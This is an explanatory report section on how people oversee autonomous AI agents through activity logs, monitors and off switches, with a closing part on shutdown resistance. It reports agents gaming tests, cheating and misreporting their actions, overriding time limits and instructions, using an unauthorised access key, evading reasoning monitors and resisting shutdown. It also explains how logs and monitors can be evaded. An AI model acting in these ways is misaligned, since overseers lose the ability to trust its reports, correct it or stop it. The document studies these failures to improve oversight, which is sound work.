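*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from Edison Scientific that analyses data in fields such as neuroscience and materials science. A scientist provides a dataset and a broad objective. Kosmos then works for up to 12 hours, running many analyses and literature searches in parallel and storing the results in a shared summary. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The final reports are much easier to use than a plain log because they link every statement to the code or publication behind it.

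Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis, 82.1% for those based on published literature, and only 57.9% for those that interpreted and combined evidence. Links to sources help less with checking this last kind, because each source can be correct while the conclusion drawn from them is wrong. In a study of cooled mouse brains, for example, Kosmos tried to rule out one explanation for some chemical changes. The data recorded only the levels of the chemicals, not how fast the brain was making them, so they couldn't show whether that explanation was correct.

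Checking a whole Kosmos run would take months. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one data analysis, so 1,500 papers and 166 analyses would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. They use this figure to estimate how much work Kosmos does, but one person would also need roughly that long to check it. The AI Scientist's developers have met the same problem on a smaller scale, and the workshop abstract for *The AI Scientist-v2* lists the time needed to verify AI outputs among the remaining challenges.

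Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents a harder test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so the answers weren't online. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for the language model and additional computing credits. The researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

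The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as real findings. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, but the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length.

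This study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

The engineering was much better than in Beel and colleagues' test, in which five of 12 experiments crashed, although the tasks and systems were too different for an exact comparison. The remaining failures were errors of judgement, which produce no error message. Both Opus agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards, even though they finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. A researcher reading the log on the second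 day could have noticed this, but with only an off switch, they would have had to restart the run to correct it.

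## What do activity logs show, and what do they leave out?

The AI Scientist's edits to its time limit were in the record of code changes, but its runaway processes showed most clearly in the computer's own monitoring tools. What a user can learn from an activity log therefore depends on which records it includes and where they came from.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every part of an agent, including the harness. In their example, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because its harness doesn't pass all the error messages to the model. A log of the model's output alone would make this failure look like bad reasoning.

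### Who writes each part of a log

A full log can contain six kinds of record:

| Kind of record | Who or what writes it | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and tool calls | The harness copies the model's requests. | Only if its tools can reach the log or the harness. |
| Results of tool calls | The tool produces them and the harness copies them. | It can influence them, for example with a script that prints "finished" whatever happens. |
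| Network and account records | A network operator or an outside service, such as a bank. | Rarely, unless it has administrator rights there. |
| Messages between agents | The sending agent writes them, and the harness copies those that pass through it. | It chooses the words, and might find a channel that nobody records. |
| Written reasoning | The model. | It composes the text but can't usually edit the stored copy. |
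| Summaries and final reports | The model. | It composes all of the text and can leave things out. |

Tool calls are usually the most dependable records the user sees, because the harness copies them mechanically. But the harness can copy only what passes through it. A command that starts a script may appear as one entry, even if the script opens hundreds of files. An agent might also start more agents through another service, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* that there was no method for detecting this.

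Outside services record much less of the agent's work, since each one receives only the requests sent to it, but their records are valuable because they show what happened after a request arrived. A bank's records show whether a payment went through, whatever the agent reported. Network records can also reveal problems. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, describes how AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test in July 2026.

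Users often get only some of these records. Staufer and colleagues found that some products provide detailed traces and others hardly any monitoring, while six show a summary of the agent's reasoning without a detailed record of its tool calls. The public documentation for many business agents doesn't make clear whether customers can follow an individual run.

### Five harmless entries

Suppose a shop asks an agent to make charts of its sales and send them to an outside designer. A shortened version of the log might look like this:

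| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 09:04 | Copy customers.csv from the sales database to the folder "project" |
| 09:31 | Run make_charts.py. Result: three charts saved in "project" |
| 11:47 | Create a link that lets anyone open the folder "project" |
| 11:48 | Email the link to the designer. Result: sent |
| 11:50 | Summary: "I made three sales charts and shared them with the designer." |

The link opens the whole folder, which still contains the customer file from 09:04, so anyone with the link can now download the customers' names and addresses. Each entry looks ordinary because sales charts often require customer data, people often share folders with designers, and the summary is true. In a real run, hundreds of entries could separate the copying from the sharing, so a reader who judged each entry by itself would probably miss the leak.

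An activity log is useful to someone with an off switch only if it records every action that matters, its entries match what happened, nobody can secretly edit or delete them, and the person reading the log can understand it.

The shop's log could easily have been incomplete. If make_charts.py had copied the customer file as well as drawing the charts, the log would have no entry at 09:04, and the reader would see only a script that makes charts. A log may also miss facts from before it begins. Ezell and colleagues point out that a browser agent's screenshots may not show whether someone accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

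"Sent" in the 11:48 entry is accurate only in that the email program accepted the message. The entry doesn't show whether the designer received it.

To understand the log, a reader has to know things it doesn't record, such as that customers.csv contains addresses and that sharing a folder shares everything inside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar case in a simulation of the company's internal work. A user asked Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret access key and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. A log would show both steps, but the reader would also need to know that nobody had given Astra permission to use the key.

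*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents can automatically produce detailed records of their work, which arguably makes their actions easier to follow than a person's. But added detail makes a log harder to read as well as more complete. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues observe in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that agents can produce thousands of words for each action, and that images may contain messages a person can't see.

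### Why a tamper-proof log can still be incomplete

Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data gives a different code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' permissions from a separate machine and records each decision in a hash chain. Each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash and on the entry's own number and contents. If someone deleted the 09:04 entry from the shop's log, the next entry's hash would no longer match, and a checking program would report the break.

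Anyone who controls the whole log can get round this by recalculating every later hash. To prevent that, the operator can regularly copy the latest hash somewhere nobody can overwrite it, such as a public register. Outsiders can rely on the register only if the operator does not control it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust a company that runs its own append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes.

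*NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains back to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. It also describes a later method by Schneier and Kelsey that protects the entries written before an intruder takes over a machine. With this method, an agent that gained control of its computer midway through a run couldn't secretly rewrite earlier entries, but it could still write false ones from then on.

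None of these methods makes a log complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for long-horizon agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The recorder guarantees that nobody has changed the events it received, but not that it received every event.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that sealing log entries can't show whether the log is complete. Two runs can have identical logs even if, in one of them, the agent also did something forbidden that never reached the log. The signatures and hashes are valid in both cases, so an auditor can't use them to determine which run took place. The paper cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The sample is small, but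 the result is what one would expect from the proof.

A log can more easily prove that an agent broke a rule than that it followed them all. One authentic entry is enough to show a violation if there is also a full record of what the agent was allowed to do. Showing that there was no violation requires more, such as a gateway that every action must pass through.

A log stored on another machine can still be incomplete. In Anthropic's hosting service, the harness supplies the entries, so the log omits any event the harness fails to report.

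### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards its next action. It can help explain an action whose purpose is unclear. In the shop's log, for example, the agent might have written before 11:47 that the folder contained customer data but that sharing the whole folder was quicker. The user would then know that the agent had noticed the problem and shared the folder anyway.

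OpenAI thinks that actions alone would be enough to detect many kinds of severe misbehaviour. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to detect this way. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a safety test may act exactly like one that lacks the ability, and only its reasoning might show the difference. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed its plan to cheat on a programming evaluation by skipping the tests of its code.

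A model's actions may not follow from the reasoning it writes. Shavit and colleagues cite early research in which models sometimes didn't rely on their written reasoning, and they warn that reading it could give users a false sense of security. Training can make the problem worse. Ezell and colleagues explain that when developers penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

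OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo. In March 2026, the evidence still looked fairly good. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave 13 models simple instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and the models mostly failed to follow them. A model with little control over its written reasoning should find it hard to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

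Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and has much more control over what it writes. Forkast puts its score for this control at 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions did significantly worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of output.

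Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long as before. A monitor can see only Astra's actions during such a task.

These results don't show that Astra behaves worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But when Astra does break them, a user relying on the log is now less likely to notice.

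It is still unclear why OpenAI's Astra has greater control over its reasoning. Forkast blames a design that lets the model do more of its work internally before producing any text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture aren't the cause, but it is still investigating. It has noticed that this control grew during training, along with the model's ability to work without written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the design and taking it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

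### Can users rely on what an agent reports about itself?

The final summary is the part of the log a busy user is most likely to read, and the agent writes all of it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gave strong evidence against trusting such accounts.

AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks that required them to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code. Each task had rules about what the models could attack and how, and nobody told them to cheat. AISI used another language model to search the full records of their reasoning and actions for anything that broke the rules or went outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI tested five models.

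Every model tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that weren't part of the task. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described the action but said it was allowed.

The models' written reasoning was also unreliable, because it often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would count as cheating and then took that action anyway.

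AISI doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive anyone, and it suggests that some may have misunderstood the rules. The tasks required hacking, so the line between permitted and forbidden actions was probably harder to see than in ordinary office work, and the rates might be lower elsewhere. But the model that searched the records may have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its figures as a minimum.

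Whether an agent lied or misunderstood, its report may describe a forbidden action as acceptable or leave it out, so the difference matters little to a user who has only the report. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve the problem, because Shavit and colleagues warn that it is likely to make up a plausible reason. AISI found the cheating by examining what the models had done.

Newer models may be more honest, but the evidence is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo also warned that low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

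### Better records and what they cost

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's requests that lets an outside service recognise the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that the label could also name the person or company responsible. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts an incident that showed the need for this. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

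Identifiers also help investigators test whether a log is complete. If the shop's storage service labelled each action with the agent responsible, an investigator could compare the service's records with the harness's log. A file copy that appeared in the service's records but not in the log would show that the log was incomplete.

An agent that breaks into a system is unlikely to identify itself honestly, and criminals have good reason to forge an identifying label. A digital signature makes forgery harder because a website can check it against a published key. Among the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Seven published stable details by which websites could recognise them, while six explicitly made their traffic look like an ordinary Chrome browser's. Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many settings to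 limit surveillance, but let services require it before a financial transaction or access to private data.

Another proposal is a real-time feed that software checks as the agent works. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't require anyone to keep a log, just as a messaging app can block a harmful message without storing the conversation. But these checks work best for problems that are obvious immediately, such as a payment above a fixed limit. To catch the shop's leak at 11:47, the software would have to keep a record of what the agent had copied at 09:04. Shavit and colleagues estimate that using the same model to check all of an agent's output could double the cost of running it, or more if the checker writes out its own reasoning. Someone also still has to respond to the warnings in time.

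A complete log is a privacy risk. If the shop's log recorded the full result of every action, it could contain a second copy of the customer file. Chan and colleagues add that as people hand more of their lives over to agents, records of the agents' actions contain more information about those people. Companies or governments could use these records for surveillance.

Deleting logs early reduces this risk but makes slow-moving harm harder to investigate. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and decides whom to hire. Any bias might become visible only after years of decisions. But Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage, which may make a full investigation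 impossible.

Unless the law sets a retention period, a developer could follow Ezell and colleagues' suggestion and keep logs longer only for riskier work, such as financial decisions. *aiAuthZ* instead erases the private contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and the decisions they record, so the hash chain still passes its checks. An investigator could then prove that the system had allowed an action but could not read the erased details.

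Text logs are cheap to store, but images are not. If a browser agent saves a one-megabyte screenshot every five seconds, a 12-hour run produces about 8.6 gigabytes. A company that runs 1,000 of these a day and keeps the screenshots for 30 days would need to store about 260 terabytes.

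## Can someone watching the logs notice trouble in time?

Even a complete log can prevent harm only if someone notices the problem, decides that it justifies ending the run and presses the switch. The agent keeps working in the meantime. The stopping delay is the time from a harmful act to the end of the activity, including the time taken to notice, decide and halt.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

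If an agent does harm at a steady rate, the number of harmful acts before the stop is that rate multiplied by the stopping delay. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one customer record every second. The user takes 15 minutes to notice and 5 minutes to decide, and the system takes 10 seconds to halt. The delay is 900 + 300 + 10 = 1,210 seconds, so the agent deletes 1,210 records. Shortening each part of the delay has very different effects:

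| Change | Stopping delay | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 min 10 s | 1,210 |
| The system halts in 1 second | 20 min 1 s | 1,201 |
| The user decides in 1 minute | 16 min 10 s | 970 |
| The user notices in 1 minute | 6 min 10 s | 370 |
| Software notices in 1 second and halts the agent without asking | 11 s | 11 |

A faster switch hardly helps, because nearly all the delay comes from the person. Fifteen minutes is optimistic for someone with other work to do. A user who checks the log every half hour and always recognises the problem takes 15 minutes on average to notice it. If they recognise it at only half their checks, the average rises to 45 minutes and the agent deletes about 3,000 records.

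The formula is less useful when a single action does all the damage. If an agent emails a customer file to a stranger, any response after the email is too late, so the user needs a warning before the agent sends it.

People can hesitate for more than five minutes even in an obvious emergency. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. An agent's user should feel more responsible for what happens than a passing stranger would. But the user's decision is harder in some ways, because the evidence in a log is often ambiguous and pressing the switch may waste hours of work.

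### Why people miss rare events

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, describes how the Royal Air Force asked for help and the psychologist Norman Mackworth began a series of experiments.

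Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, summarises the best known of these experiments. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface, one step every second, and had to report the occasional skipped step. Shalev says the pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* says it skipped 12 times in half an hour. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

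Participants missed more skips after the first 30 minutes, and performance stayed low for the rest of the session. A break restored it completely. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but the National Academies chapter puts it at about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories whose participants had about 30 signals an hour to detect. The detection rate fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two, so participants missed many signals even when they were fresh.

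Trying harder doesn't seem to solve the problem. Mackworth told one group to be especially alert when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this had no effect. Feedback on performance and interruptions such as a telephone call did help.

Researchers still disagree about why watchers miss signals. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may stop looking for a while. Or they may learn how rare signals are and want stronger evidence before reporting one. This last explanation would be a particular problem for overseeing agents that usually behave well, because a user who has read 50 clean logs has good reason to expect the next one to be clean.

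A log could be easier to monitor than Mackworth's clock because its entries stay on the screen, whereas a skipped step on the clock is gone in a moment, and people miss brief signals more often than lasting ones. Complex tasks can also hold attention better than simple ones. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they still missed some signals.

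But Mackworth's participants knew what to look for, while a log reader may need to spot a kind of mistake nobody has described to them. Harmful entries may also be much rarer than one in 100. According to the same chapter, people detect rarer signals less accurately and more slowly.

If the half-hour limit applies to logs, watching a 12-hour run properly would take at least two people, alternating every 30 minutes. That would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

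### Relying on an automated aid

Most users will probably rely on software to tell them when to look at the logs. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid instead of checking other information. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, and commission errors when they follow the aid's advice despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who used only their instruments did better overall.

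*Automation* reports on a comparison of the same events with and without an automated aid. Having the aid caused the omission errors but modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the missed events are. Professional pilots might have done better than students with a basic simulator.

Adding a second person may not help. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid didn't report. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong, but no less likely to miss events it didn't report. So two employees who both wait for the same warning aren't two independent checks on an agent.

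The problem also occurs outside aviation. Alberdi et al. (2009) analyse how computer-assisted operators come to make omission errors, using a case study of software that helps detect cancer.

### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. One of the remaining tasks is watching for rare failures, which people do badly. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument applies closely to a user with a log and an off switch.

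Bainbridge cites Mackworth's research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants made operators write a log by hand to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can presumably read a log just as inattentively.

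Her second objection, that the "human monitor has been given an impossible task," would apply even to someone who never got tired. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and uses more information, the person can't check those decisions as they happen. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle that question.

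This seems too strong for many agents. A person may not be able to check a statistical model with thousands of variables but still recognise that the agent should not be opening the payroll database. Users can often enforce simple limits on work they don't fully understand, if the limits are clear in advance.

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is too late to control. She thought automatic systems should fail obviously. A Level 5 agent can similarly hide a problem when it works around obstacles. Its log may show a series of reasonable, successful repairs while the underlying problem gets worse.

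Much of Bainbridge's paper is about operators who must take over by hand after their skills have faded. A Level 5 user can't take over, so that problem disappears, but the user still has to understand what is happening before deciding whether to stop the agent. She noted that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A user who opens the log nine hours into a run because of an alarm has had no such preparation.

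She advised automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown can work if the process can safely continue for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By this standard, automatic shutdown suits a research agent in a sandbox, because stopping it loses only some computing time, but an agent halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system is a harder case.

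More than three decades later, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) concluded that the problems Bainbridge raised were still unsolved, despite extensive research and many accident investigations.

### Blaming the watcher

After an accident, whoever had the off switch is an obvious person to blame. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised people's freedom to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

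Green found two flaws in these policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem more legitimate and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm, which shifts the blame to human operators who have little control over the system. Green cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

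The policies in Green's review mostly concern individual decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit, where an official can at least consider each case. A Level 5 user has less control than that official because they can't correct individual actions, and someone who notices a problem in the logs 20 minutes late may have done as well as anyone could. The user still shouldn't be excused completely, because they may have chosen the task, given the agent access to sensitive accounts and ignored a clear warning. But the developer should answer for giving the user only an off switch.

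Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. Oversight of an agent could be tested similarly by planting known faults in realistic logs and measuring how many users find them, and how quickly. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is still becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy.

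### Software as the first reader

A monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads the log and flags entries for a person to examine. It can read every entry at the same speed for days. Its main weakness is that when harmful actions are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real. Checking all of the roughly 1,009 alarms at two minutes each would take about 34 hours.

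Analysts who defend computer networks already work under these conditions. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how they have to investigate large numbers of automated alerts, most of which are false positives. The work is monotonous, so the vigilance problem remains, except that the person is now watching a list of alarms instead of the log.

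Catching more harmful actions barely changes the proportion of alarms that are false. A monitor that caught all ten would still raise about 1,000 false alarms. The developer can reduce that proportion much more by setting a stricter threshold, so that the monitor flags only actions that look more suspicious, or by having the monitor judge whole tasks instead of single actions. In the table below, the figures for the stricter threshold are invented but plausible. In the last row, the 100,000 actions are divided into 1,000 tasks, with each harmful action in a different task.

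| What the monitor does | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each action, catching 95% and wrongly flagging 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Uses a stricter threshold, catching 80% and wrongly flagging 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Judges each task once, catching 95% and wrongly flagging 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

The stricter threshold removes nine tenths of the false alarms but misses two harmful actions, compared with an average of 0.5 under the looser one. That might be a sensible trade if the harmful actions waste computing time, but reckless if they involve payments.

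The calculation that makes judging whole tasks look like the best option assumes that the monitor is as accurate about a task as about a single action. Grouping the existing alarms by task would achieve much less. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions at random, a task with 100 harmless actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The monitor has to assess how the actions fit together while the task is still running, because a verdict at the end comes too late to stop anything.

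### Warning before the harm

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built a monitor that tries to predict harm from the sequence of an agent's actions. It is meant for cases like the shop's data leak, where each step looked harmless. At every step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor then uses twelve rules to assign one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated.

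The monitor then uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely the agent is to move from one level to another. It models these moves as a Markov chain, which assumes that the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. It uses these estimates to calculate the probability of a violation within the next few steps, and raises an alarm if that probability is above a chosen threshold. For example, once an agent on a research or communication task reaches the "mild" level, its estimated chance of a violation within five steps is 85%. For system administration and debugging, the estimate is below 5% at every level.

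To test the monitor, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, producing 357 runs that averaged about eight steps each. They used 285 runs to fit the monitor and 72 to test it. The monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. They also had another model, Claude Haiku, judge each step separately. Haiku detected 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%.

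The monitor's score may mostly reflect the fact that some types of task were much riskier than others in this simulation, since the monitor was given the type of each task. All 100 research and communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every run of the first two types, without reading any steps, would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs.

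The definition of a violation was also crude. If an agent read sensitive data and then sent an email, the labels could count this as a leak even if the agent had removed the private details first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation rate. They also urge caution about their finding that every agent eventually violates safety if it runs unsupervised forever. The model guarantees this result because its measures of data exposure and tool use can never go down, but real agents finish their tasks and stop.

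Violations would probably be much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, where 38 of the 72 runs contained one. In the test, about 36 of the monitor's 40 alarms were correct. If only 10 in 1,000 runs contained a violation and the monitor were equally accurate, it would raise about 126 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be correct.

A warning of 3.7 steps also gives a person very little time. If the agent acts once a second, the warning comes less than four seconds before the harm. With 30 seconds between steps, it comes just under two minutes before, still less than the five minutes the user needed to decide in the earlier example. But it is plenty of time for software to pause the agent.

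What an agent writes can be a poor guide to what it will do next. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses "safety drift" to describe an agent refusing a malicious request in writing and later starting to carry it out. Several models did this in tests, often beginning with a step that looked minor, such as inspecting files. According to the paper, this happens because the refusal is only text and the control program lets the agent continue planning. A person who saw the refusal in a log might reasonably conclude that the danger had passed and stop reading. A control program that ended the run whenever the agent refused would remove this problem, but it would also stop some harmless runs.

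### Does an automatic pause still count as Level 5?

An automatic pause stops the agent without waiting for a person to notice the problem and decide what to do. If the monitor checks each action before the harness carries it out, it can prevent even the first harmful one, as long as it detects the danger. The agent then stays paused while the user reads the log, even if that takes 20 minutes.

False alarms now delay the run itself. At one action a second, 100,000 actions take about 28 hours. If the agent pauses at each of the 1,009 alarms and the user takes five minutes to deal with each one, the run takes another 84 hours. The stricter threshold reduces this delay to nine hours, and the monitor that judges whole tasks reduces it to about an hour and a half. A user facing 1,009 pauses would probably start approving actions without reading them, much as people do when an agent asks for permission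 at every step.

If the user decides whether the agent may continue after the pause, they are acting as an approver, and the agent is at Level 4 rather than Level 5 at that point. Between alarms, the user is still only an observer. Safin and Balta's checkpoints have a similar effect, but they happen at fixed steps, while this pause happens only when the monitor finds something suspicious.

If the monitor ends the run for good, the agent remains at Level 5, because the user has no new way to influence it. The software has only pressed the off switch sooner than the user could. The agent also remains at Level 5 if a second program reviews the pause and decides whether to resume, since the definition concerns only the user's involvement. Ending the run is the simplest of these designs and suits work that is cheap to repeat. When runs are expensive and false alarms are common, asking the user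 is better, even though the agent then no longer fits the strict definition.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also suggest a milder response, in which the monitor blocks one action and lets the agent carry on. This is risky with a Level 5 agent, which is designed to find another way when something blocks it. If the monitor stops the agent from emailing a file, the agent might upload it somewhere instead. Pausing the whole run is safer, provided the agent can't work around the pause too.

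## Will the agent let itself be switched off?

A user who presses the off switch and a monitor that pauses a run both rely on the agent not interfering. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which an agent prevents or delays its own shutdown, whatever the cause. An agent can do this without fearing death. It might calculate that it can't finish its task once it is off, or it might misread the request to stop.

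### Why almost any goal favours staying on

An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it an instinct to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that an agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if it is dead. The same applies to an agent that writes economics reports or sorts invoices. If an agent picks whichever actions make success most likely, and one of those actions makes shutdown less likely, it has a reason to take that action. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps.

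To resist being switched off, an agent needs a reason to resist, information that it can be switched off, and a way to prevent it. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. People can switch MuZero off whenever they like because it lacks that information and has no way to stop them. An agent with a command line, web access and a set of passwords may have both the information and the means to resist.

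Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form, in which avoiding shutdown is the best course for most goals an agent could have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that what holds for most possible goals reveals little about how any particular agent will behave, and that feasible technical fixes could remove the threat. The first objection is a good reason not to predict the behaviour of today's agents from the mathematics alone, but it is less reassuring to a developer who can't tell which goals training has produced.

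### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. Their model has a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what *U* is. It has three choices:

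1. It can act at once and bypass the human, which gives *U*.
2. It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
3. It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which gives *U*, or switches it off, which gives 0.

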